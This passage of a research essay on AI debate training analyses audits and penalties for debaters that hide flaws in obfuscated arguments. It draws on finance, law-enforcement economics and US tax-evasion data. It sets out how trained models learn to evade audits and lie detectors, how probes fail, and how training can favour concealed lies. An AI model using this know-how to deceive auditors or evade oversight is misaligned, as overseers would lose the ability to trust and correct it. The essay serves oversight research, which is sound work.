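For arguments of this size, d can be well above zero. If d is one in four and the trainers audit one debate in a hundred, a penalty of 400 times the gain is enough. The case against audits therefore applies only to arguments that are large relative to the audit. Barnes and Christiano describe a similar limit for debate itself. Debate may verify arguments too large for unaided humans to understand, but these may still have to be small relative to the computation used in training.

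Even a complete check of a physics argument could miss the flaw. The formula d = k/N assumes that the auditor always recognizes a false step when checking it. If the auditor recognizes it only half the time, d is half as large. The mistake might also be in a link between claims, so the auditor has to check whether each claim follows from the ones below it. Since the two sides' confidence in the end claims differed so little, a flawed claim could look much like a sound one.

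Checking every step could also count against honest debaters. In their notes on an honest argument about icebergs, Barnes and Christiano concede that the honest side would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular claim. To fix this, the honest debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on an iceberg, including its buoyancy in air. An auditor who examined every step would have found a weak one, even though the argument's conclusion was true.

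Nobody seems to have measured d for these arguments. When a reader of the post asked whether the researchers had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaw, the reply was "not systematically." According to the reply, humans may not be naturally good at building such arguments, but machine-learning models might be. Models could also write much larger trees than people can. The physics debates are therefore weak evidence of how well an audit would find flaws in the obfuscated arguments a trained model would write.

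### Tampering with financial products

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem in finance, including the use of a large fine. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) model a bank that sells many derivatives, each of which depends on a pool of assets such as mortgages. Some classes of assets are "lemons", which default much more often than the rest. Only the seller knows which classes these are. If the seller mixes the assets at random, the lemons spread thinly across the pools and do little damage.

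A dishonest seller can instead put extra lemons into some of the pools. Each derivative pays out unless defaults in its pool pass a threshold, and the number of defaults normally varies by about the square root of the pool's size. So in a pool of 10,000 assets, a few hundred extra lemons are enough to make the derivative likely to fail. Arora and colleagues call the group of rigged products a booby trap.

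The buyers can see which assets are in which pool. With unlimited computing power, they could check every possible set of lemons for one that appears too often in some group of products. Real buyers can't, because this amounts to finding an unusually dense cluster hidden in a huge random network, which computer scientists believe is intractable for the sizes in question. That intractability is an assumption, like the difficulty of factoring, and a better algorithm could overturn it.

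Arora and colleagues consider a contract under which the seller pays a huge fine if anyone later finds a booby trap, even after it is known which assets defaulted. This works in their simplest model, where every asset in a lemon class defaults. The defaults reveal which assets were lemons, and buyers auditing the products can use this information, which they lacked at the time of sale, to find the rigged ones.

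But hindsight can fail when good and bad assets behave more alike. Suppose the default rate in a good class can be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, and in a lemon class anywhere from 50 to 80 percent. The lemons are worse on average, but half of the good classes have default rates in the same range, so the lemons are hidden among them. Arora and colleagues think the booby trap would still be hard to find. They prove this only for a somewhat different model, and only by assuming that a related search problem is hard.

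The fine could also punish honest sellers. A seller who has to satisfy many constraints when assembling the pools might unknowingly create a suspicious cluster, and a buyer who found it, by luck or with a lot of computing power, could collect the fine.

These results are theoretical, and Arora and colleagues warn that testing them on historical data may be difficult, partly because there is no public record of firms' derivative trades. Still, in their model of detection after the fact, the buyers are in nearly the same position as an auditor facing an obfuscated argument. The buyers could use simple statistics on how many assets each product depends on to detect that somebody had rigged some of the products. They might still be unable to identify which ones, and under the contract the seller would owe nothing until they did.

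## What an audit can establish besides the location of a flaw

An auditor who can't find the wrong step in an argument may still be able to prove something else against the debater. Trainers could attach the penalty to any of three findings:

- a particular step is wrong
- the conclusion is false
- the debater knew that the conclusion was false

Each finding an audit can make has its own detection probability d. In the RSA-2048 debate, d is close to zero for finding the false step but close to one for showing that the conclusion is false, because a quick test proves that the number is composite.

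An argument with a bad step can also reach a true conclusion, as the honest iceberg argument did. In the mathematics experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge ruled only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning counted as correct.

Whether a debater knows that its conclusion is false is also a separate question. In the basic problem both debaters know that it is, but Barnes and Christiano's recipe for obfuscated arguments starts from an answer "that may or may not be true." A debater can follow the recipe on a question it can't answer, and the answer it defends may turn out to be true.

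| Argument | Is a step wrong? | Is the conclusion false? | Did the debater know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "RSA-2048 is prime" | Yes, but nobody can find it | Yes, and a quick test proves it | Yes |
| The honest iceberg argument | One step is hard to defend | No | No |
| The recipe, used on an open question | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |

### Punishing false conclusions

If trainers punish false conclusions, a debater gains no protection from adding levels to its argument. The detection probability is then the chance that the audit learns the right answer, which depends on the question, not the argument. An auditor who knows the right answer can reject a false conclusion just as easily whether the argument for it has ten end claims or a trillion.

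Trainers can sometimes have a known answer to audit against if they ask a question that they have already settled and the debaters have not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two sources of such questions: research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, and tasks that an expert finds easy to judge and a layperson finds hard. The paper proposes them for testing oversight methods, but trainers could also use them for audits.

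An audit can also establish the answer by experiment, without anyone reading either side's argument. For example, if the debate is about what happens to the water level when an iceberg containing some object melts, an auditor can freeze the object into a block of ice, float it in a tank, and mark the water level before and after the ice melts. This takes far more work than judging the debate.

An auditor can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, but that may take longer than the training run, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, an event has a 98 percent chance of happening. The honest debater says 98 percent, and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time.

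Their solution is to score debaters on the probability they gave to what happened. With a logarithmic score, the exaggerating debater gains 0.02 points over its opponent when the event happens and loses 5.3 points when it doesn't, for an average loss of about 0.09. Audits are meant to supply this kind of rare, severe penalty. It works here because the outcome always becomes known, so d is one.

### Questions that nobody can check

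One objection is that trainers who know the answers don't need a debate, since they would normally reward the model for matching those answers and do without a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concedes this about its own mathematics problems, whose correct answers were available but deliberately kept out of debate training. Debate is meant for tasks such as open-ended research, where no answer key exists and d for a false conclusion may be zero.

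One reply is that trainers could mix checkable questions in with the others, and the honesty learned on them may carry over. Suppose the trainers know the answers to one question in ten, withhold them from the debater, and check all of these questions. If the debater can't tell which they are, every lie has a one-in-ten chance of exposure, and a penalty of ten times the gain from lying is enough to offset that gain. If it can tell, it can be honest on the checkable questions and lie safely on the rest.

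Models can probably tell the two kinds of question apart when they look different. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes a small classifier (0.6 billion parameters) that separates finance questions with easily checked answers from open-ended analysis. Its F1 score, which combines the share of checkable questions it finds with the share of its picks that are right, was 0.95.

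Suppose a debater did equally well on both counts with 1,000 questions, of which 100 were checkable. It would recognize 95 of the 100 and mistake five open questions for checkable ones. Of the 900 questions it judged open, five would be checkable. If it lied only on those 900, each lie would have a 1 in 180 chance of being exposed, and the penalty would have to be 180 times the gain instead of ten times.

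That classifier's task was easy because calculations and multiple-choice questions look nothing like open-ended analysis. Recently solved research problems would be much harder to tell from unsolved ones. The reply is therefore most plausible if trainers choose withheld questions that resemble the questions they care about, which limits how many they can find.

Even a debater that can't tell the questions apart might learn something other than honesty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a distinction from Christiano and colleagues (2021) between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents as true, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence available. Both earn the same reward on questions where the evaluator always gets the right answer, so training on those questions doesn't favor the direct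 translator. They differ only on questions where the evaluator can be wrong, which is where trainers need the honesty to carry over. The paper proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will then behave as it would for an ideal evaluator.

Experiments on carry-over are discouraging, though none of them involved penalties in debate. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to get accurate judgments on hard questions using labels only for easy ones, or no labels. In one method, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to statements about which of two numbers is larger, and used it to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Given one of each, the probe ranked the safe sequence higher 87 percent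 of the time on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67 percent of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The methods did worse on other tests. When the researchers asked whether public statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead. Most methods also assigned about as much confidence to political value judgments, which have no agreed right answer, as to mathematics. No method did well on all the tests. However, these methods steered existing models with prompts and probes, and a long training run with penalties might have a stronger effect.

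In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on tasks that included judging whether a short program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a computer can confirm, or answer "correct," which passing tests can't prove. The researchers gave a fixed reward for "correct" without checking it, and a larger one for a confirmed bug.

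With a large enough reward for bugs, both models recognized most buggy programs but also began to condemn sound ones. The share of correct programs judged correct fell from 80 to 45 percent for one model and from 74 to 52 percent for the other. The training carried over from one kind of program to the other, but it made the models more inclined to call programs buggy without improving their judgment. Penalties on checkable questions could similarly teach a debater to favor the kinds of answers that audits rarely refute.

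Bowkis and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that if trainers can't evaluate answers to the questions they care about, they can't directly measure whether honesty has carried over to those questions. They can rehearse on finished research by treating it as open and looking up the results afterward, but whether the rehearsal resembles the real case is a matter of judgment. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* identifies transfer to domains without checkable answers as the most critical open question for debate training in general.

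### The price of punishing honest mistakes

Under strict liability, as Polinsky and Shavell define it, the state punishes anyone who causes harm. Under fault-based liability, it punishes only those who also failed to meet some standard of behavior. Strict liability is easier to apply because the state needs to know only the harm, while under a fault rule it must also work out what the person should have done.

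A penalty for every false conclusion is a form of strict liability. It requires only the right answer, but it also falls on debaters who made an honest mistake. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the one that the debater believes is wrong with probability m. An audit that learns the truth condemns an honest debater with probability m, and condemns a debater that argues against its own belief with probability 1 − m. As with other false alarms, only the difference between the two deters, so the condition becomes

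a × d × (1 − 2m) × F ≥ G.

The table compares the smallest penalty that deters with the penalty needed for a debater that is never wrong. It also gives the loss an honest debater should then expect.

| Chance that an honest answer is wrong (m) | Penalty needed | Honest debater's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 times as large | 0.01 G |
| 10% | 1.25 times as large | 0.13 G |
| 30% | 2.5 times as large | 0.75 G |
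| 45% | 10 times as large | 4.5 G |

An honest debater expects to lose very little on questions it nearly always gets right. On a question where it does little better than guessing, it expects to lose several times what a liar could gain, so it would do better to decline to answer if the rules allow it. The questions debate is meant to settle are probably toward the bottom of the table.

Polinsky and Shavell note the same effect in law, where the risk of mistaken liability discourages people from useful activities such as driving. Bottman and Oblomkov produced it by giving a small model grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70 percent of the time when it answered, so answering should have scored higher on average than "I don't know" as long as the penalty stayed below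 about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of about three, probably because training improved its accuracy, but almost stopped at a penalty of about nine.

Strict liability also makes sense only if debaters choose their own answers. If the rules assign one side a false answer, as in some earlier debate experiments, strict liability penalizes that side for following the rules.

A fault rule would spare honest mistakes, but the trainers need a standard that an auditor can apply. They could punish a risky way of arguing, whether or not the conclusion turns out to be false. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. The fine has to be $10 million if it is for the spill but only $1 million if it is for using the tank, and an inspector may find it easier to spot a bad tank than to trace a leak.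 Similarly, trainers could ban arguments that rest on statements nobody can settle.

Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would support such a ban and found none that worked. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how a debater would really have reached its belief, but neither do many honest arguments, because an expert who relied on intuition has to give a lay judge explicit steps instead. Obfuscated arguments are long and a single error can ruin them, but the same is often true of honest arguments. Banning arguments with these features would therefore deter honest debaters from making complex arguments.

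### Showing that the debater knew

The other possible standard of fault is knowledge, under which a debater is punished only for defending what it believed to be false. An auditor would need evidence of that belief, and for an AI model some of the evidence might come from its internal activity.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. In ten training runs, a model learned from its reward to claim that nearly every statement followed. They had fitted a probe to the model before this training and did not change it. Given one statement that followed and one that didn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99 percent of the time, so the model had not lost the distinction. But the probe's scores had shifted, and with the original cutoff it classed 55 to 98 percent of the statements that didn't follow as following.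 An auditor who relied on that cutoff would have missed most of the false claims, and resetting it requires puzzles with known answers.

Probes also have trouble with unfamiliar material, which makes a debater's answer to a hard question one of the least promising places to use them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, which flatter a user's opinion. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes failed to carry over to harder tasks. A model may not keep a stable distinction between what is true and what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by giving models examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then asking about surprising truths and common misconceptions. As pre-training continued, the models switched back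 and forth between answering by what is true and answering by what sounds true.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, made such a detector part of the reward. Their models answered questions about information they had just received, so a false answer contradicted that information. The detector examined every answer. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, so a lie gained one point over the truth if it went undetected and lost two if it was caught. On average, lying should have scored lower than telling the truth once the detector caught more than a third of lies.

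In practice, a third was far too low. When the models could try many answers during training, they lied more than 85 percent of the time unless the detector caught at least about 70 to 75 percent of the lies in the original data. The calculation assumes d stays fixed, but these models learned to word their lies in ways the detector missed. Models that learned only from a fixed set of examples lied less than 25 percent of the time with detectors of realistic accuracy.

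A knowledge rule has another weakness, which better detectors would not fix. A debater can avoid the penalty by never working out whether its answer is true, since it can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing that.

### What a clean audit tells the judge

Most audits of obfuscated arguments will find nothing, and the judge then has to decide what a clean result is worth. Suppose that 100 of 200 arguments contain a flaw, and that sound arguments always pass an audit. If d is 90 percent, the audit catches 90 of the flawed arguments and passes the other ten along with the 100 sound ones. The chance that an argument with a clean audit is flawed has fallen from 50 percent to 10 in 110, or about 9 percent. In general, starting from even odds, it is

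(1 − d) / (2 − d).

If d is 1 in 10,000, the result is 49.9975 percent. The judge has learned almost nothing, even though the audit may have taken experts weeks. The judge would need about 23,000 independent clean audits of that kind to learn as much as from one clean audit with a d of 90 percent.

Sound and obfuscated arguments look alike when someone samples their steps. If an auditor checks 100 end claims of an obfuscated argument with 20 levels, the result differs from that for a sound argument in only about one in 10,500 audits. Barnes and Christiano add that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so a long record of finding no error isn't conclusive either.

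The honest physics arguments often required the judge to be at least 99 percent sure. A clean audit can bring a judge from even odds to that level only if its detection probability, d, is about 99 percent. To reach that d on a 20-level argument, an auditor with no clues would have to check more than a million claims. An audit that compares the conclusion with a known answer can provide the same certainty without reading any of them.

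A judge may also misread a clean result that should settle the matter. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models a game in which a scorekeeper might have started lying about every result. One verified result, printed beside the scorekeeper's report of it, was enough to show whether the scorekeeper was lying. A model with 72 billion parameters caught every lying scorekeeper, but it called an honest one a liar 38 percent of the time, even when nothing in the game had changed and the report matched the verified result. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, and were well behind the current best, so a stronger judge that can reason before answering might do better.

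## How debaters can respond to penalties by hiding flaws better

A penalty can change how a debater lies as well as whether it lies. If an audit is less likely to find a well-hidden flaw than an obvious one, a larger penalty gives the debater more reason to hide flaws well. The debater may then hide its flaws better, which lowers d, the chance that an audit finds them, and cancels some of the added deterrence.

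Economists call efforts to escape detection "avoidance." A driver who fears speeding fines can slow down, but can also buy a radar detector. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) models offenders who can reduce their chance of getting caught, and concludes that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Becker's case for rare enforcement and extreme fines depends on fines costing society almost nothing, which is no longer true once offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught.

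Trainers can tolerate a debater that wastes effort on concealment, but not concealment that works. The danger for them is concealment that takes little effort. In Malik's model, the drawback of high fines is that offenders put a lot of effort into concealment, but this would help trainers because it would use up the debater's gain from lying.

Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, calls the effect of punishment a "mixed message." A longer sentence for securities fraud discourages fraud, but it also gives those who still commit it more reason to cover it up. Punishing the cover-up too, as laws against perjury and obstruction of justice do, gives offenders a reason to cover up the cover-up, and so on without end. Punishment alone could discourage every layer of cover-up only if each layer carried a harsher penalty than the one beneath it, and Sanchirico doubts that a court could tell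 the layers apart.

Trainers would face the same problem if they banned arguments that rest on statements nobody can settle. A debater could switch to statements that only look easy to settle, and auditors would need to recognize those.

Sanchirico prefers procedures that reduce the protection offenders get from each hour or dollar they spend on concealment. For example, lawyers can use notes while questioning a witness who has none, which makes a detailed lie harder to keep consistent. Prosecutors can offer deals to employees who secretly kept copies of documents, so that shredding the originals achieves less. Making concealment harder may not be enough, because offenders may try harder in response.

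### A firm that can make itself hard to inspect

The model that fits debates best is about factory pollution. In *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (1994), Heyes considered a firm that can influence how likely an inspection is to find a violation. For example, the firm might buy more land so that sensors outside the fence are farther from the pollution source, or add clean but useless areas to the plant for inspectors to look at.

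The firm makes two choices. It spends x on care, which reduces v(x), the chance of an illegal discharge. It also buys n units of concealment at a price of b each. With a as the chance of an inspection, d as the chance that an inspection detects a discharge, and F as the fine, the firm minimizes its total expected cost:

x + b × n + v(x) × a × d × F.

More frequent inspections, more thorough inspections and larger fines all make the firm take more care if it can't change n. If it can, only more thorough inspections reliably do so. Heyes assumes that a more thorough inspection makes further concealment less useful, so the firm conceals less and takes more care.

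More frequent inspections and larger fines have two opposing effects. They make a discharge more expensive, which encourages care, but they also make concealment more valuable. A firm that conceals more has less reason to be careful, and it may end up taking less care than before. Heyes shows that higher a or F increases care if and only if

(d_n)² < d × d_nn,

where d_n is the slope of d as n increases and d_nn is the rate at which that slope changes. In words, each further unit of concealment must remove a smaller fraction of the remaining chance of detection than the unit before it.

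In one of Heyes's examples, a plant has one illegal outlet and twenty legal ones, and an inspector checks one outlet at random. The first legal outlet halved the chance of detection, from 1 to 1/2, but a twenty-first would cut it by less than 5 percent, from 1/21 to 1/22. The condition holds, so larger fines still make this firm more careful.

Destroying documents could work the other way. If the chance of detection is proportional to the number of surviving copies, each copy shredded removes a larger share of the remaining chance, from a tenth for the first of ten copies to all of it for the last. A larger fine could then persuade a firm to shred everything and stop taking care. Heyes saw no reason to expect the condition to hold in general, and recommended more thorough and possibly less frequent inspections wherever firms have a lot of control over how easily they can be inspected.

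### When concealment absorbs the whole penalty

An obfuscated argument is exactly on the boundary of Heyes's condition. When an auditor checks a fixed number of claims at random, each extra level halves d, so (d_n)² equals d × d_nn. Heyes does not work out this case, but it follows from the model in a few lines.

Suppose every unit of concealment reduces d at a constant proportional rate κ, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, when each unit halves d. The firm buys care until the last dollar spent on it saves exactly one dollar in expected fines, and it buys concealment until the last unit saves exactly its price:

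−v′(x) × a × d × F = 1

κ × v(x) × a × d × F = b.

Here v′(x) is the slope of v(x). Dividing the first equation by the second gives

−v′(x) / v(x) = κ / b.

The inspection rate and the fine cancel out, so as long as the firm is buying some concealment, its level of care depends only on how well concealment works and how much it costs. If the government doubles the fine, the firm buys one more unit of concealment, which halves the detection probability d and leaves the expected fine the same.

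For example, suppose the chance of a discharge is 1/(1 + x), every discharge is detectable unless the firm conceals it, and each halving of d costs the firm 2. The table compares a firm that can conceal discharges with one that can't.

| Inspection rate × fine | Care without concealment | Chance of a discharge | Care with concealment | Chance of a discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 10% | 1.9 | 35% |
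| 200 | 13.1 | 7% | 1.9 | 35% |

Making audits more thorough can fail in the same way. Doubling the number of random checks has the same effect as doubling the audit rate or the penalty, and adding one more level cancels that effect. Heyes's result about thoroughness does not apply, because extra random checks do not make the next level less effective at hiding the flaw. In this model, a more thorough audit changes how much care the firm takes only if it lowers κ, the rate at which concealment reduces detection. An auditor who could often tell which branch contains the flaw would lower κ.

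### The penalty needed when each level halves detection

The firm in Heyes's model can make an accidental discharge less likely but can't rule one out, whereas a debater can avoid the penalty entirely by arguing honestly, at least if audits raise no false alarms. A large enough penalty will therefore deter the debater from lying, because hiding the flaw would take more effort than the lie is worth.

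Suppose an auditor checks one end claim at random, so that an argument with n levels has d = 1/2^n. Each level costs the debater c in reward, perhaps because judges are less likely to side with a long argument. The total cost of lying is then

c × n + aF / 2^n.

The first term is the cost of hiding the flaw and the second is the expected penalty. An extra level is worth adding as long as it reduces the expected penalty by more than c. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives the best number of levels, log2(aF ln 2 / c), and the cheapest dishonest plan costs

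c × (log2(aF ln 2 / c) + 1/ln 2).

Dishonesty stops paying when this is at least G, the gain from an undetected lie. Rearranging gives

aF ≥ c × 2^(G/c) / (2.718 × ln 2),

where 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. With G = 1 and c = 0.05, aF must be at least about 27,800. Trainers who audited every debate would need a penalty 27,800 times the gain, and trainers who audited one debate in a hundred would need 2.8 million times the gain. (The formula allows fractions of a level. With whole levels the threshold is about 26,200.)

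At that threshold, the debater's best lie has between 18 and 19 levels. The levels reduce its profit by 0.93, while the expected penalty reduces it by only 0.07. The expected penalty is 0.07 at any value of aF if the debater chooses the best number of levels. Larger penalties therefore deter the debater only by making it add levels, and each doubling of aF adds just one level, which reduces the profit by 0.05. Raising aF from 100 to 1,000 reduces the profit from lying from 0.41 to 0.24.

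The cost of a level has a very large effect because it is in the exponent. The table gives the smallest penalties that deter when G = 1.

| Cost of a level (c) | Penalty if every debate is audited | Penalty if one in 100 is audited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 340 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 5,400 |
| 0.05 | 27,800 | 2.8 million |
| 0.025 | 14.6 billion | 1.5 trillion |

If adding a level uses up none of the debater's gain, no finite penalty is enough, because the debater can always add another. If each level uses up a fifth of the gain, ordinary audits and moderate penalties work. We don't know which row describes a real debater. Small values of c seem plausible for a language model that can easily produce long arguments, unless the judge or the rules penalize length.

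Trainers could deduct reward for every level, but honest debaters would lose reward too. Suppose an honest argument on the same question needs ten levels. The dishonest debater can then use ten more levels before honesty becomes the better choice, which makes the required value of aF 1,024 times as large. At c = 0.05, it rises from 27,800 to about 28 million. Deducting reward for length works well only when true answers have much shorter arguments than false ones.

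Limiting the number of levels in an argument is more effective. With a limit of ten, d can't fall below 1/1,024, so an aF of 512 is enough when c = 0.05, and 1,024 is enough even when c = 0. But the limit also rules out honest arguments that need more than ten levels.

Better auditors would help most. Suppose an auditor follows one path down the tree, has a 70 percent chance of choosing the right branch at each fork, and checks the single claim at the end. Each level then reduces d by 30 percent instead of 50 percent. With c = 0.05, the required value of aF falls from 27,800 to about 65. Checking 100 claims at random instead of one would reduce it only to 278. Sanchirico recommends this kind of change, which reduces the protection the debater gets from each added level.

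### What US tax audits missed

The best evidence on how people respond to audits they can evade through sophisticated concealment comes from American tax records. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined random Internal Revenue Service audits of 105,167 taxpayers for the tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 taxpayers in the top 1 percent by reported income. Auditors found that people had failed to report about 4 percent of true income overall, but only 0.6 percent in the top 0.01 percent of the income distribution. These figures include honest mistakes as well as deliberate evasion.

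Judging by audits alone, the very richest Americans appear unusually compliant with tax law. Guyton and colleagues could check this because the government began a crackdown on offshore accounts in 2008. It obtained records from foreign banks and created a disclosure program that let people who came forward pay penalties and avoid criminal prosecution. The researchers examined the tax returns of 50,020 people who joined the program and 31,752 who reported an account in a tax haven for the first time between 2009 and 2011. An earlier study had found that most of the second group had been evading tax.

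In earlier random audits, auditors had checked whether some of these people were complying with the rules on reporting foreign accounts. They had flagged fewer than five of the 98 they checked in the disclosure program and fewer than five of the 41 in the other group. So for this kind of evasion, d was probably no more than about 4 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second.

The samples are small and biased toward audits that failed, because anyone an audit had caught would have had less left to disclose. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at all the random audits. These found hardly any undeclared foreign accounts, whereas nearly 7 percent of the top 0.01 percent appeared in one of the two disclosure groups. That share is a lower bound on how many had been hiding accounts, provided that most people in the groups had been evading.

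Ordinary audits, which the IRS aims at returns it finds suspicious, provide another check. They covered about 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent each year. Even if nobody else in the group evaded anything, the extra tax these audits identified implies that the group evaded at least 1.2 percent of what it owed, compared with the less than 0.05 percent implied by the random audits.

The random audits also missed income from partnerships and S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on the business's profits. Auditors examining an owner rarely examined the business's own return, and they found about 5 percent of this income unreported. Separate random audits of S corporations themselves, for 2003 and 2004, found about 20 percent unreported.

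Guyton and colleagues then estimated how evasion would be distributed if the audits had caught both kinds. They used three sets of assumptions, in which Americans' offshore wealth, for example, ranged from $750 billion to $1.5 trillion. The table shows each income group's share of all unreported income.

| Income group | Random audits alone | Low estimate | Main estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
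| Bottom 90% | 61% | 50% | 42% | 34% |
| Next 9% | 28% | 30% | 25% | 22% |
| Top 1% | 11% | 21% | 33% | 44% |
| Top 0.01% (part of the top 1%) | 0.6% | 2% | 8% | 15% |

In the main estimate, the top 1 percent failed to report 9.2 percent of their true income, compared with 2.3 percent according to the random audits. The low and high estimates are 5.6 and 14.9 percent.

To explain the pattern, Guyton and colleagues extend the standard economic model of tax evasion by letting taxpayers pay a fixed cost to hide their evasion from auditors. In their model, the chance of a penalty is again a × d.

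In the model, under plausible assumptions about attitudes to risk, everyone above some income pays for concealment, because the fixed cost becomes trivial next to the amount at stake. Concealment also becomes more attractive if the tax authority does more of the audits that concealment defeats, because someone who expects an audit has a reason to set up a shell company, while someone unlikely to face one can evade openly. Audit rates were in fact highest at the top of the income distribution, where sophisticated evasion was most common.

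The data fit this explanation but do not show that audits caused the concealment. Rich people also have better advisers and more complicated finances, so they might hide income offshore whatever the audit rate. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare similar taxpayers who faced different audit rates.

A debater in training is in some ways like a very rich taxpayer. Learning to write obfuscated arguments may be difficult, but the debater can use the skill in every later debate, so the effort per debate is small. The crackdown on hidden accounts worked because foreign banks held records that courts could demand. An important difference is that nobody, not even the debater that wrote it, has a record of the false step in an obfuscated argument.

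### How uncertain the tax estimates are

The main criticism of the estimates is of how they correct for differences between auditors. Some auditors find much more than others, and official statistics use this difference to estimate what the rest missed, assuming that the best auditors find everything. The correction is large, since about two-thirds of estimated underreporting does not appear in the random audit data, according to *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”* (Iselin and Reck, 2024).

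The first version of *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) multiplied the evasion auditors had detected by a factor of usually a little over three. It estimated that the top 1 percent failed to report more than 20 percent of their true income. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter objected that this estimate was biased upward. They argued that a taxpayer with a lot of detected evasion had probably faced a thorough auditor who left little to find, so the multiplier should be smaller.

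Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, replied that the same method gives too small a multiplier to people who faced a weak auditor. Suppose one auditor in ten finds all evasion and the others find a fifth of it. On average they find 28 percent, which implies a multiplier of about 3.6, but the correct multiplier is 1 for taxpayers with a thorough auditor and 5 for everyone else. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear. Reck, Risch and Zucman conceded that a test using Auten and Splinter's multipliers suggested that their own might be too high at the very top.

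The 2025 version uses a different method, and its main estimate is 17.1 percent, with considerable uncertainty about how to divide the correction among income groups. Auten and Splinter have also produced lower estimates. Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) includes a defense of those estimates on the grounds that they fit many years of audit data. That defense is weak here because the disagreement is partly about what the audits failed to find.

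For deterrence, the size of the estimates matters less than the finding that random audits missed most offshore evasion. Reck and colleagues note that the 2021 criticism did not dispute this finding. Comparing auditors couldn't have revealed the missed evasion, since even the best auditors hardly ever found offshore accounts. Trainers would have a similar problem if they estimated d by having several experts audit the same debates, because the experts' disagreements would reveal only the flaws that at least one of them caught.

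### How training selects for hidden flaws

A debater can learn to hide flaws from audits without knowing about the audits or intending to evade them. Training favors whatever earns the most reward, and a debater keeps the reward for a flaw that audits can't find. Cundy and Gleave's models learned to word their lies in ways that a lie detector missed, and rewards alone could produce that result.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the trainers audit one debate in a hundred, the penalty is 200, and a debater argues in one of three ways:

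- An honest argument for the losing side earns 0.
- A plain lie earns 1, but an audit has a 90 percent chance of exposing it. The expected penalty is 1.8, so the average reward is −0.8.
- An obfuscated lie earns 0.8 after the cost of hiding the flaw, and an audit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it. The expected penalty is 0.0002, so the average reward is still about 0.8.

In a common simplified model of learning, each way of arguing becomes more or less frequent at a rate that depends on its average reward. Suppose the debater starts with 50 percent honest arguments, 49 percent plain lies and 1 percent obfuscated lies. (In one unit of training time, the model multiplies each share by 2.718 raised to the power of the average reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent.)

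| Training time | Honest | Plain lies | Obfuscated lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| 6 | 29% | 0.2% | 71% |
| 8 | 8% | 0.01% | 92% |

Under the penalty, plain lies disappear quickly and honest arguments become more common at first. But obfuscated lies keep spreading, and by the end they have displaced nearly everything else. The share of audits that find a flaw falls from 44 percent to about one in 5,000, although by the end the debater is lying in 92 percent of debates. Trainers who measured honesty by audit results would wrongly conclude that they had almost eliminated lying.

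Heyes predicted a similar rise and fall in environmental enforcement and called it "regulatory fade." A firm can take more care as soon as fines go up, but may need years to replace its plant with one that is harder to inspect. Compliance therefore jumps at first, then declines as firms get better at hiding violations. Heyes advised waiting for this adjustment before judging whether a change in enforcement has worked, and the same advice applies to a training run.

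The example assumes that the debater sometimes writes obfuscated arguments at the start of training, because training can't reinforce something that never happens. If only one debate in a million contained an obfuscated lie at the start, such lies would need about 12 more units of training time to become dominant, and a short run might end before then.

A debater that learns gradually might also fail to reach obfuscation. If aF is 100 in the earlier case, where each level lowers the debater's payoff by 0.05 and halves d, a lie with fewer than eight levels has a lower expected payoff than honesty. A debater that began with plain lies might therefore become honest before it learned to write a lie with eight levels, the fewest that make lying profitable.

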